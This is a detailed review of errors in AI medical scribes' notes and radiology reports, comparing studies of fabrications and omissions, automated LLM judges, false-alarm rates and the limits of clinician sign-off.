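Hospitals that have given up routine transcription can still have a specialist check a sample of documents. The Joint Commission suggests checking a random 1% of those made with speech recognition, preferably before they enter the record. A hospital that produces 100,000 notes a year would check 1,000 of them. If 7.8% of its notes contained a clinically significant error, as in the 2016 sample, the specialist would find at most 78 such notes, and about 7,700 others would enter the record unchecked. Sampling can therefore measure the error rate and give physicians feedback, but it catches few individual errors. Software could read every document, as *RadCLARE* does for radiology reports in Chinese. In a test on 1,000 reports, it detected 437 of 506 errors.

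Editing by a third party can also fail. The Joint Commission describes a woman with diabetes whose dictated discharge summary was sent abroad for editing and came back listing 80 units of insulin instead of 8. A hospital nurse copied that dose when passing on her details to a rehabilitation facility, without checking the transfer order or the reconciled medication list. The patient received the wrong dose and died. Better editing might have saved her, as might a rule requiring staff to check any dose in a dictated summary against the medication list before using it.

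## Errors in notes drafted by ambient scribes

An ambient scribe can also invent text when a language model drafts the note from the transcript, and most errors in scribes' notes seem to arise at this step.

### From transcript to note

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, assessed transcripts and notes separately. In a quiet room, they played recordings of 14 simulated clinic visits to four commercial scribes and one free one. They compared the transcripts with professional transcripts, counting only errors that could affect the note, then checked each note against a list of key facts two clinical experts had drawn up for that case.

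| Platform | Transcript errors per visit | Share of those errors that reached the note | Key facts wrong or missing in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 21.1% | 16.7% |
| B | 6.3 | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| C | 20.9 | 15.6% | 22.1% |
| D | 22.1 | 25.7% | 23.3% |

Only about a fifth of the transcript errors reached the note. The language model probably recovered the meaning from context in some cases, and in others the garbled detail wasn't needed in the note. Platforms C and D made more than three times as many transcript errors as platform B, yet their notes were about as accurate. Better speech recognition would probably have helped most with medications, since many medication errors seemed to start as wrongly transcribed words. The free platform, E, supplied no transcript, and 46.1% of the key facts were wrong or missing in its notes.

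In their audit of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues gave one scribe finished transcripts instead of audio, so none of its errors could come from speech recognition. Still, 21.3% of its notes contained at least one error that survived a strict review.

The note's template is one likely cause of invented content. Vendors rarely publish their templates, but Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who all worked for the scribe maker Tortus AI, printed the prompts they tried with GPT-4 in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. One prompt has places for vital signs, examination findings and test results, and for the dose, frequency and indication of every medicine. The place for a dose is there even if the patient mentions a tablet without giving one.

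The same prompt forbids the model to add anything that isn't in the transcript, and offers "[NOT MENTIONED]" as an alternative. But it also tells the model to "always document if drug allergies are present or not". If nobody mentioned allergies, these instructions conflict. "No known allergies" is a common entry in medical notes, so a model could easily write it instead of "[NOT MENTIONED]".

Changing the prompt can make a large difference to the number of errors. An earlier version produced 4 major fabrications (ones that could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment) in 25 notes, and the version described above produced 1. Asgari and colleagues partly attribute the improvement to a new instruction to write "unknown" when information was missing, but the counts are small and the prompt changed in several other ways. Another approach had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript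 and then write the note from that list. It produced 25 major fabrications and raised major omissions from 24 to 47, so an extra processing step can increase omissions as well as fabrications.

### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues' audit, published in August 2026, is the most detailed public account of scribes' errors. They ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed products. The consultations were 57 mock ones with British general practitioners, 45 simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 that the team wrote. One product used transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, in different formats. The other two used recordings and produced one note each per consultation. One consultation produced a note from only one product, which left 565 notes.

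To search broadly for errors, Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for a single type of error on 11 passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It found 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each one using the full note and transcript, and a third model settled their disagreements.

The process left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several passes could find the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Counting notes avoids this double counting, because each note counts once however many findings it has.

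The rate was 21.3% for the scribe that received transcripts and 40.4% and 42.3% for the two that received audio. Speech recognition may not explain the difference, because the products differ in other ways, and the team warns against ranking them. The rate also varied by consultation, from 43.4% for notes on the British consultations to 18.3% for notes on 30 scenarios that the team had filled with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Those details therefore don't explain the high overall rate, but a different mix of consultations would have changed it.

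Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the models had verified. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician with no other role in the study agreed with all 12 she saw. This is good evidence that most of the findings are real errors. But the clinicians also saw 13 candidates that the models had rated highly important and then rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine. In total they accepted 45 of 46 items, and the samples contained no deliberately false ones. The strict review may have rejected many real errors, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they saw.

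The authors work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They did not use the company's products in the audit. They released all the findings, the supporting transcript quotations and the prompts, but withheld the notes because of the scribe vendors' terms. So outsiders can repeat the method on other notes but cannot fully check these results.

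#### Where the errors cluster

Software grouped the findings by their descriptions. The five largest groups contain more than half of them.

| Type of error | Findings | Distinct errors (approximate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | Cetraben, a skin cream, becomes cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
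| Spoken diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, and the note has the advice but no diagnosis |
| Relative time turned into a date | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| Examination invented for a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | The patient's account appears as the clinician's findings |

All the missing diagnoses in the table came from the scribe that received transcripts, and they occurred in both of its note formats. All the invented examinations came from the other two scribes. A hospital that tested only one product could easily miss a type of error that is common in another.

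Invented examinations appeared in the notes of ten consultations, not only the telephone call about a rash. In all ten, the transcript shows that no examination took place. Fox and colleagues could not calculate how often this happens because they had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote. A related group of 13 findings involves measurements. In one, the note listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the clinic's vital signs and recorded the spoken 37°C as 13.7°C.

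Another 32 findings concern tests that the clinician had only planned. At the end of one consultation, the doctor arranged a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as done in clinic that day. The next doctor to read that note might look for the result or assume somebody had already checked it.

Some of the errors may reflect the test conditions. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities lowers the share of notes with a verified error from 31.3% to 27.3%, and excluding invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. Excluding the dates is harder to justify, because a scribe in a clinic would know the date of the visit but could still misinterpret "last December". The rate for scribes connected to a patient record could also differ from 24.8%, because the record might prevent other errors,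 such as wrong medicines, or introduce new ones.

### How the review standard changes the count

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their own instructions affected the result. They had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again under a more lenient instruction. The original instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any reasonable defence of what the note said, such as paraphrase, normal documentation practice or justified clinical inference, and to reject it when in doubt. The new instruction was to keep anything that a reasonable person would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

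| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first and last rows cover the same notes, candidates and model, but the share of candidates verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient review verified every candidate in this sample that the original panel had verified, plus 889 more. Depending on which review is used, one could report errors in about a quarter of these notes or in nearly all of them.

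Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude did. Using both models, with a third to settle disagreements, gave almost the same result in this sample as using Claude alone.

No single percentage is correct, because "error" covers everything from a wrong dose to a sentence under the wrong heading. The difference is clearest for misplaced text, where the strict panel verified 4.3% of the candidate errors in the sample and the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%. A doctor might well want a misplaced sentence moved, but few would call it a safety problem. The 31.3% seems best read as a rough minimum for these consultations, covering errors that are hard to dispute.

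The measured error rate also depends on how reviewers look for errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found them in 6.2% of the same notes. The automated reviewer may have been too sensitive, but the clinicians probably also missed some errors. In the census, clinicians who only had to judge suggested errors accepted nearly all of them.

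### Four studies with different denominators

Biro and colleagues tested two commercial scribes with scripts from 11 real outpatient visits. A medical resident read the doctor's lines, a researcher read the patient's, and the resident then checked the draft note for errors. Two residents performed each script with each product, producing 44 notes. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the notes. Of these, 88 were omissions, only 10 were additions, and most of the rest were irrelevant or misplaced text.

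Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to review 450 notes on mock consultations. Two doctors checked each sentence, and a senior clinician resolved disagreements. The doctors marked 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes as fabricated, and 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts as containing relevant information that the notes had left out.

| Study | Main result | Omissions as a share of errors | Authors' commercial ties |
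|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Errors in 70% of 44 notes | 69% | None declared |
| Anderson and colleagues | 26.3% of key facts wrong or missing in 70 notes | 76% | None declared |
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of note sentences fabricated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted | 90% | Employees of a scribe vendor |
| Fox and colleagues | Verified errors in 31.3% of 565 notes | 23% | Employees of an evaluation company |

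The studies by Biro and Anderson are not entirely independent, because two researchers worked on both. Anderson's 26.3% includes the free platform, and the average for the four commercial platforms is 21.3%.

The vendor's 1.47% is a rate per sentence, and a note has many sentences, so it can't be compared directly with the other results, which look far worse. Asgari and colleagues' own counts can yield several very different headline figures.

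| Possible headline | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of note sentences that are fabricated | 191 ÷ 12,999 | 1.5% |
| Fabricated sentences per note | 191 ÷ 450 | 0.42 |
| Share of notes with a fabrication, if fabrications fall at random | 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ | about 35% |
| Fabrications as a share of all errors | 191 ÷ (191 + 1,712) | 10% |

The third row uses the average length of a note, 29 sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being fabricated, a note has about a 65% chance of containing no fabricated sentences. The same set of notes could therefore support both a vendor's claim that 98.5% of sentences are free of fabrication and a critic's claim that about a third of notes contain at least one fabricated sentence.

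The share of notes with a fabrication is probably below 35%, because the fabrications were concentrated in some notes. The prompt that first extracted a list of facts produced 54 fabrications, more than a quarter of the total, in only 25 notes. The 1.47% rate averages over good and bad prompts, so it does not represent the error rate of a finished product. The 450 notes also seem to include a set that clinicians wrote for comparison.

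The 35% figure and the census's 31.3% measure different things, although they are close. The census figure includes omissions and leaves out anything that failed the strict review. The two studies share some material, since Asgari and colleagues drew most of their transcripts from the same collection of mock British consultations. Even with the same consultations and denominator, their results would differ if their reviewers applied different standards.

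### Notes written by people

An error rate for ambient scribes is hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians make similar errors. Biro, Anderson and Fox did not measure this. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more fabrications but fewer omissions than the language model's notes.

They also claim that their best prompts beat a published rate of one error and four omissions per human-written note. For one of those prompts, they cite 1 major fabrication and 10 major omissions in 25 notes. But the published human rate does not appear to be limited to major errors. With its 74 minor omissions included, this prompt made about 3.4 omissions per note, only slightly fewer than four. Another prompt did better, at about 2.2. Both results may overstate how well the prompts perform, because the team developed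 them by repeatedly testing on the same small set of consultations.

Fox and colleagues cite another vendor's comparison, in which raters found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The 20% may be somewhat too high, since a rater who has only the conversation may count a physician's unspoken observations as hallucinations.

Clinicians outperformed AI scribes more clearly in the largest comparison without a vendor's involvement. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters, who did not know which ones clinicians had written, scored the notes on ten aspects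 of quality, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination.

Clinicians' notes scored higher than those drafted by ambient scribes in all five cases. The widest gap was in a case of acute back pain, where clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and scribes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner, a medical publication. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that clinicians scored 42.2 and scribes 34.8 for chest pain, and 38.4 and 32.8 for heart failure. Scribes did especially badly when the recording had background noise or the speakers wore masks.

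These scores measure overall quality and don't count the facts a scribe invented. The rating scale is also imprecise. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on the original version of the scale had a correlation of only 0.07. But random disagreement between raters would tend to hide a difference between humans and scribes, and would be unlikely to produce a consistent one. A more serious limitation is that the clinicians wrote from a recording and had no patients to see. In a busy clinic, they might have written shorter and less careful notes.

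The study also compared human notes with unedited drafts, although clinicians are supposed to correct a draft before signing it. It is good evidence that a scribe's draft is worse than a note a clinician writes with time to concentrate, but it does not show that a corrected draft would be worse than the note the same clinician would have written at the end of a long day.

### The balance between fabrication and omission

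Omissions outnumbered fabrications in the studies by Biro, Anderson and Asgari. In the census, 23.1% of the verified findings were omissions, while 62.8% were additions or incorrect statements.

Fox and colleagues attribute their low share of omissions to their method. Their reviewers verified 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can check the transcript for a suspected fabrication, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The reviewers also rejected a suspected omission if the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, which explained 10 of 40 rejections that the team examined.

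Strict review can't fully explain the low share of omissions. In the sample that the team reviewed twice, omissions made up only 31.1% of the candidate findings before any review, so accepting every candidate would still have left their share far below that in the other studies. The search itself probably matters more, because only one of the 11 targeted passes looked for omissions, while two or three of the others could find the same invented examination. When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of findings, 15.4% had a verified omission, close to the 18% that physicians reported in a clinic pilot by Taylor and colleagues.

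Anderson's method, by contrast, may detect omissions more readily than fabrications. It uses a list of facts that belong in the note, so every missing fact has an entry on the list, but an invented name or examination may not. Error counts also depend on how errors are classified. In one census consultation, the patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps and the note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. That could count as one incorrect statement, or as an omission and a fabrication.

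Any count of omissions also depends on what the note should have contained. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, studied rehabilitation sessions in which the therapists' notes contained about one word for every 13 spoken. A note has to leave out nearly everything in such a conversation, and two careful clinicians could disagree about which details to keep. Using the therapist's own note as the standard does not solve this, because that note may include things nobody said aloud, which an audio-based scribe could not have known.

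A typical fabrication seems to be more serious than a typical omission. The doctors in Asgari's study rated 44% of fabrications as major, but only 17% of omissions. However, omissions were so much more common that major omissions still outnumbered major fabrications by 286 to 84. The true gap may be smaller, because the study counted sentences, and a single missing fact can take several sentences of conversation. Similarly, nine of the 13 errors that Anderson and colleagues considered capable of causing severe harm or death involved omissions.

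Scribes seem to leave out more than they invent, and omissions probably account for at least as many of the serious errors. Fabrication still needs separate attention because it can hide an omission. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which makes missing information harder to notice. For example, a doctor might ask about allergies if that field were blank, but would have no reason to ask if the scribe had filled it with a false entry.

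Omitting an allergy from a note and inventing one can both be dangerous. In Anderson's study, two platforms left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy, so another clinician might have prescribed aspirin. In the census, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. If that patient was having a heart attack, the entry could have led someone to withhold aspirin, which might save their life.

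Reducing one kind of error can increase another, as with silence filters for speech recognisers. When Asgari and colleagues switched from their original prompt to one of their best, omissions fell but fabrications rose slightly, although most of the new fabrications were minor. A buyer should therefore ask for both rates, measured on the same notes.

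## Automated checking of notes against their sources

Scribe vendors and researchers often use an LLM judge to check notes against the transcript. Judges are fairly good at finding statements that the transcript doesn't support, but poor at finding facts in the transcript that the note leaves out.

### Checking a note statement by statement

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has had chest pain on the stairs for a week, takes a blood pressure tablet whose name she has forgotten, and once got a rash from penicillin. The doctor says he will arrange a heart tracing. Software checks the draft note by splitting it into single claims and looking for a passage in the transcript that supports each one.

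| Statement in the note | Closest passage in the transcript | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain on exertion for one week | Pain on the stairs for a week | Supported |
| Takes a tablet for blood pressure | A blood pressure tablet | Supported |
| The tablet is amlodipine 5 mg | Name forgotten, no dose | Unsupported |
| Heart tracing performed | The doctor will arrange one | Contradicted |

Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because the note probably had both claims about the tablet in one sentence, and a judge that gives one verdict per sentence might pass the whole sentence when only one claim is right. This check cannot find the missing penicillin reaction, because it starts from the statements in the note and none of them mentions the reaction. To find it, the software has to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note.

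The judge's instructions determine what counts as supported. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who conducted the census of three scribes, published the prompt for a judge that their company uses in production in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. One of the prompt's examples of a fabrication is much like the amlodipine error. However, the prompt tells the judge to accept conventional phrasing, so if a doctor says "heart sounds clear", the note may record "no murmurs, gallops, or rubs". This avoids many needless flags, but it also means that a note can pass with specific findings attributed to the doctor that he never voiced. The prompt excludes omissions, so a note that passes may still leave out an allergy.

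### Five hundred notes with one known error

To test whether a judge can find omissions, researchers need notes known to lack a particular fact. Notes written by clinicians proved a poor reference for this. When Fox and colleagues had a model audit 98 of them against their transcripts, it found material discrepancies in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in one public collection and 7.1 in another. The audit was strict, and the notes in the first collection were meant to be brief, but scoring a scribe against clinicians' notes would still penalise it for recording details the clinician left out.

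The team instead had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the clinician's note to match. They tested the listing method on consultations whose facts people had already written down, and it recovered 646 of 650. They then made 500 flawed copies of the repaired notes, removing one fact in 298 copies and adding or altering one statement in the other 202.

Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. Of 126 attempts at complete removal, 55 failed the team's checks. The benchmark therefore also includes partial omissions, in which a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remains elsewhere in the note.

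The main test compared eight judge designs built on one GPT-family model. They differed in whether the judge checked only for support or also for completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it ran once or eight times. Paired discrimination measures how often a judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin, counting ties as half:

$$D = P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{clean}})$$

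A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

Even these results overstate how well the judges would work in a clinic, where there is no error-free version of the same note for comparison. When judging single notes, the design that did best at paired discrimination flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. The yes-or-no judges that also checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

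Rewording the production judge's instructions helped only a little. Deleting the instruction to exclude omissions lowered its detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an explicit instruction to report them raised the rate to 25.6%. Each of the three versions wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

The choice of model also matters. A Gemini model using one of the same prompts flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and about 2% of the complete ones, much better than any of the eight GPT designs. It still did worse on omissions, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.96 on added or altered content.

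### Why omissions are harder to find

A judge can compare a statement in the note, such as "the tablet is amlodipine 5 mg", with the transcript, but if the note omits the penicillin rash, it contains no words about the rash to check. According to Fox and colleagues, *AbsenceBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that models also had trouble detecting omissions outside medicine, even when they could see the original and edited documents side by side. The models' F1 scores for insertions ranged from 86.2% to 99.5% by document type, and their scores for omissions were 56.9% lower on average.

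Fu and colleagues trace this to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the others. A gap contains no text for the model to attend to. When they put placeholder markers where text had been removed, the models recovered much of the lost accuracy. A note checker can't add such markers, because placing them requires knowing what is missing.

Listing the transcript's facts first avoids the problem, because the model can then search the note for a specific fact, such as the penicillin rash. Fox's team measured how much each part of this approach contributes, using 151 pairs that they had kept out of all prompt development.

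| Judge | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| One overall score, with room to reason at length | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with both the list and the reasoning | 0.699 |
| A separate verdict on every fact | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. Most of the rest seems to come from requiring the model to give a definite answer on each fact. Some of these rows are based on a single run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

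### Two methods that find some omissions

Fox and colleagues got usable results from two methods. One is a pipeline of three models. The first lists the facts from the transcript without seeing the note. The second discards weak entries and grades the rest by clinical importance. The third checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

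The other method is a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser called GEPA, that tells the model to list the facts and check each one before giving a score. The prompt looked useless at first because the test settings didn't let the model carry out the instruction. When the settings allowed it to reason, the model gave nearly all complete notes 10 out of 10, so the software could flag any note that scored lower.

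| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

On the 151 pairs, the pipeline's rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of omissions, while averaging the verdicts caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. Averaging does worse because a note that lacks one of 38 facts still contains 97% of them, so it scores almost the same as a complete note. Extending the rule to less important facts would catch 59.0% of omissions in the full set, but it would also flag 35.7% of complete notes, since good notes routinely leave such facts out.

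A hospital using the pipeline would also need a separate check for fabrications. Adding an invented statement to a note doesn't remove any of the listed facts, so the pipeline scored only 0.661 on added or altered content, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt.

Both the pipeline and the single prompt fail when a fact is missing from one part of the note but mentioned in another. For example, the examination section might no longer record a tender abdomen while the assessment still mentions "the tenderness". The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), which is about its false-alarm rate.

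In 55 of the benchmark's 61 such pairs, the information was still in the note but under a different heading. A checker could arguably ignore these cases if the doctor reads the whole note, but a doctor who looks only at the allergy list will not see an allergy mentioned in the plan. Checking each section separately might solve this, though the team has not tried it.

#### From constructed errors to real notes

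The pipeline works much like the process that built the benchmark, which could give it an unfair advantage. Its designers also sell evaluation tools. A simpler fact-by-fact checker with entirely different prompts did about as well in paired discrimination on the same 151 pairs, which is some evidence against an unfair advantage. A physician also agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best of the eight designs, but he was one of the authors. No outside clinician has confirmed that the removed facts belonged in the notes.

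The results changed a lot on real scribe output. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from their census, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of those with no verified error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out more than one fact, so a checker has more to flag.

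Some of the apparent false alarms may be genuine omissions that the census's strict reviewers rejected. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission and named the right omission in 34 of them. After the researchers chose a new cutoff using the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. A cutoff set on test notes can't be trusted on a scribe's actual output.

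### Proofreading radiology reports

Automated checkers have been used for longer in radiology, but most of them check only the text of a report, not whether it matches the scan. They look for typing errors, impossible measurements, and contradictions, such as a fracture that is on the left in the findings and on the right in the conclusion.

Early tests used errors that researchers had planted. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports. GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists and 80.0% for less senior ones. It took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human took 25.1. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) planted 397 errors in 100 reports and left 20 reports unchanged. GPT-4o found 88%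 of the errors, and two open models that a hospital could run on its own computers found 73% and 79%. The four models tested raised only one false alarm in 80 checks of error-free reports. But the flawed reports had a median of four errors each, whereas most reports in ordinary work have none.

More recent studies use errors that radiologists made in routine work. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used errors from one hospital's records of corrected reports. For *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior radiologists labeled 95,582 ordinary reports, of which 4.6% contained an error visible in the text. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 reports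 from an American intensive-care database. The Chinese error checker *RadCLARE* is the only one of the four that radiologists used in live work.

| Study | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% of 120 errors | 3% of 100 error-free reports |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 | 99% of 4,431 reports with errors | About 1% of 91,151 error-free reports |
| Kim and colleagues, best version | 14 reports with errors, misses unknown | 74 reports |
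| *RadCLARE* | 86% of 506 errors | 58 reports |

In the first of these studies, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the radiologists, who found 78% to 80% of the errors. The comparison may slightly favour the model because the researchers used it to help find candidate errors for the answer key, although a senior radiologist made the final decisions.

Qwen3 also detected 96% of the omissions in its study, which looks very different from the results on scribes' notes. In that study, an omission usually means that the report describes a finding but leaves it out of the conclusion. The findings section already gives a short list of facts to look for, so the task resembles the easier version that Fox's team created by listing facts first.

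*RadCLARE* provides the only evidence about error rates in practice. After a hospital in Wuhan introduced the software, the share of finished reports with an error fell from 4.19% to 0.85%. These figures are hard to trust. The researchers could not review every report by hand, so the software apparently did the counting, and both percentages would omit any errors it cannot detect. The 4.19% also seems too low, because experts had found 506 errors in 1,000 of the earlier reports. If only 4.19% of those reports contained errors, each flawed report would have had about 12.

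The study also had no comparison group, and nearly all the errors were spelling mistakes. The rate of confusions between left and right, which matter more to patients, fell by about 62%, from 363 in 571,264 reports to 212 in 873,030. That would be a worthwhile improvement if real, but the study did not measure whether it prevented harm.

### False alarms when serious errors are rare

In the simplest version of their system, Kim and colleagues used a single prompt to find errors. It flagged 12 reports with a real error and 179 without one, so reviewers dismissed about 15 flags for every useful one. A checker can produce this ratio even if it is usually right about error-free reports, because there are so many of them. If a share $\pi$ of notes has a serious error, and the checker flags a share $d$ of those notes and a share $f$ of the others, then the proportion of its flags that are correct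 is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes, of which 20 lack a critical fact and 980 are complete. The following figures apply the two omission checkers' benchmark rates to these notes.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Critical omissions found | 8 | 12 |
| Critical omissions missed | 12 | 8 |
| False alarms | 26 | 61 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 24% | 16% |

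If each flag takes two minutes to check, a reviewer needs just over an hour to go through the pipeline's flags, which identify eight omissions. The single prompt finds four more, but checking its flags takes nearly two and a half hours. At the 22.4% false-alarm rate from the census notes, the pipeline would raise about 220 false alarms instead of 26, although some of those would point to lesser omissions worth fixing. Reviewers who dismiss most flags may stop reading them properly.

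A separate verification step can reduce false alarms. In the best version of Kim's system, one prompt lists possible errors and another tries to rule them out. This cut false alarms from 179 to 74, while the number of reports with a confirmed error rose from 12 to 14. Many of the original false alarms came from reading sentences too literally. In one report, the software flagged normal great vessels in the chest and a compressed vein in the abdomen as a contradiction. The team reviewed only flagged reports, so the number of errors that all versions missed is unknown.

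### Errors inherited from the transcript

A checker that compares a note with the transcript treats the transcript as correct. If a scribe copies the invented "I take Metformin" from the transcript of the earlier ankle consultation into the note, a statement-by-statement check will find the matching sentence and pass the error.

Listing the facts first could even make this error worse. Metformin would go on the list of facts the note should contain, so the checker might flag a note that correctly left it out. A doctor who trusted the flag would add a drug to the note that the patient doesn't take.

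Fox and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on real recordings, where the first version of their fact-listing prompt sometimes led the model to state garbled speech as fact. This was one of four faults that led them to reject 19 of 57 lists. They then told the model never to treat a garbled or contradictory passage as established, and after this and several other changes they rejected only four. Such a rule works only if the transcript looks wrong, so it would miss an error that reads normally, such as "I take Metformin."

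Checking against the audio should catch some of these errors, but none of these studies tested it on clinical notes. The closest parallel is a tool that checks radiology reports for confusion between left and right. Yi and colleagues report that it was 97.4% accurate on 898 flagged reports when it used only the text, and 98.3% accurate when it also used the images. The gain was small because most of the errors could already be detected from the text. Audio might help more with invented sentences, which often don't contradict the rest of the text.

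A fairly cheap way to use the audio is to run a second recogniser from another developer and compare the transcripts. The other services that Koenecke and colleagues tried did not repeat Whisper's fabrications, so a comparison would probably have exposed most of them. But agreement doesn't prove that a word was spoken, because different models can invent the same short word, such as "yeah". The two recognisers would also disagree about many ordinary words, creating more false alarms. A scribe could limit the comparison to passages about medicines, doses, allergies and yes-or-no answers, and play the few disputed seconds to the clinician.

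A note can be checked against the recording of the visit only while that recording exists, so the check has to run before anyone deletes it. The audio cannot show whether a silent examination was normal or whether the patient shook her head, so the checker has to ask someone who was in the room about those entries.

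## Clinician review and sign-off

People often argue that fabrication in AI scribes' drafts is tolerable because a clinician who was in the room reviews every note before signing it and removes whatever the software invented. Kaiser Permanente provides scribes to more than 25,000 clinical staff, and Daniel Yang, a vice president there, told Good Morning America, "The technology is not perfect, and that's why physicians are reviewing it."

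In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of which address scribes directly. Those 13 treat the clinician's check as the central safeguard, but regulators rarely specify how much time it needs or what counts as an adequate check. Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further than most by wanting scribes to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone reviews it. Atiku calls the general pattern the "drafting fiction", because the label "draft" makes the software's output seem safe and leaves the clinician to answer for its errors.

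The argument holds only if the clinician reads the draft, remembers the consultation, notices the error and corrects it.

### Reading and remembering

Clinicians who use AI to write documents say they don't check everything. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Users who trusted the software more tended to check less, although 64% of the 56 had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Most of them used ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries, so the 70% may not apply to AI scribes. It may also be too high, since people tend to overstate how careful they are.

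Careful checking takes time. *For the record*, a review of the technology, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 consultations a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

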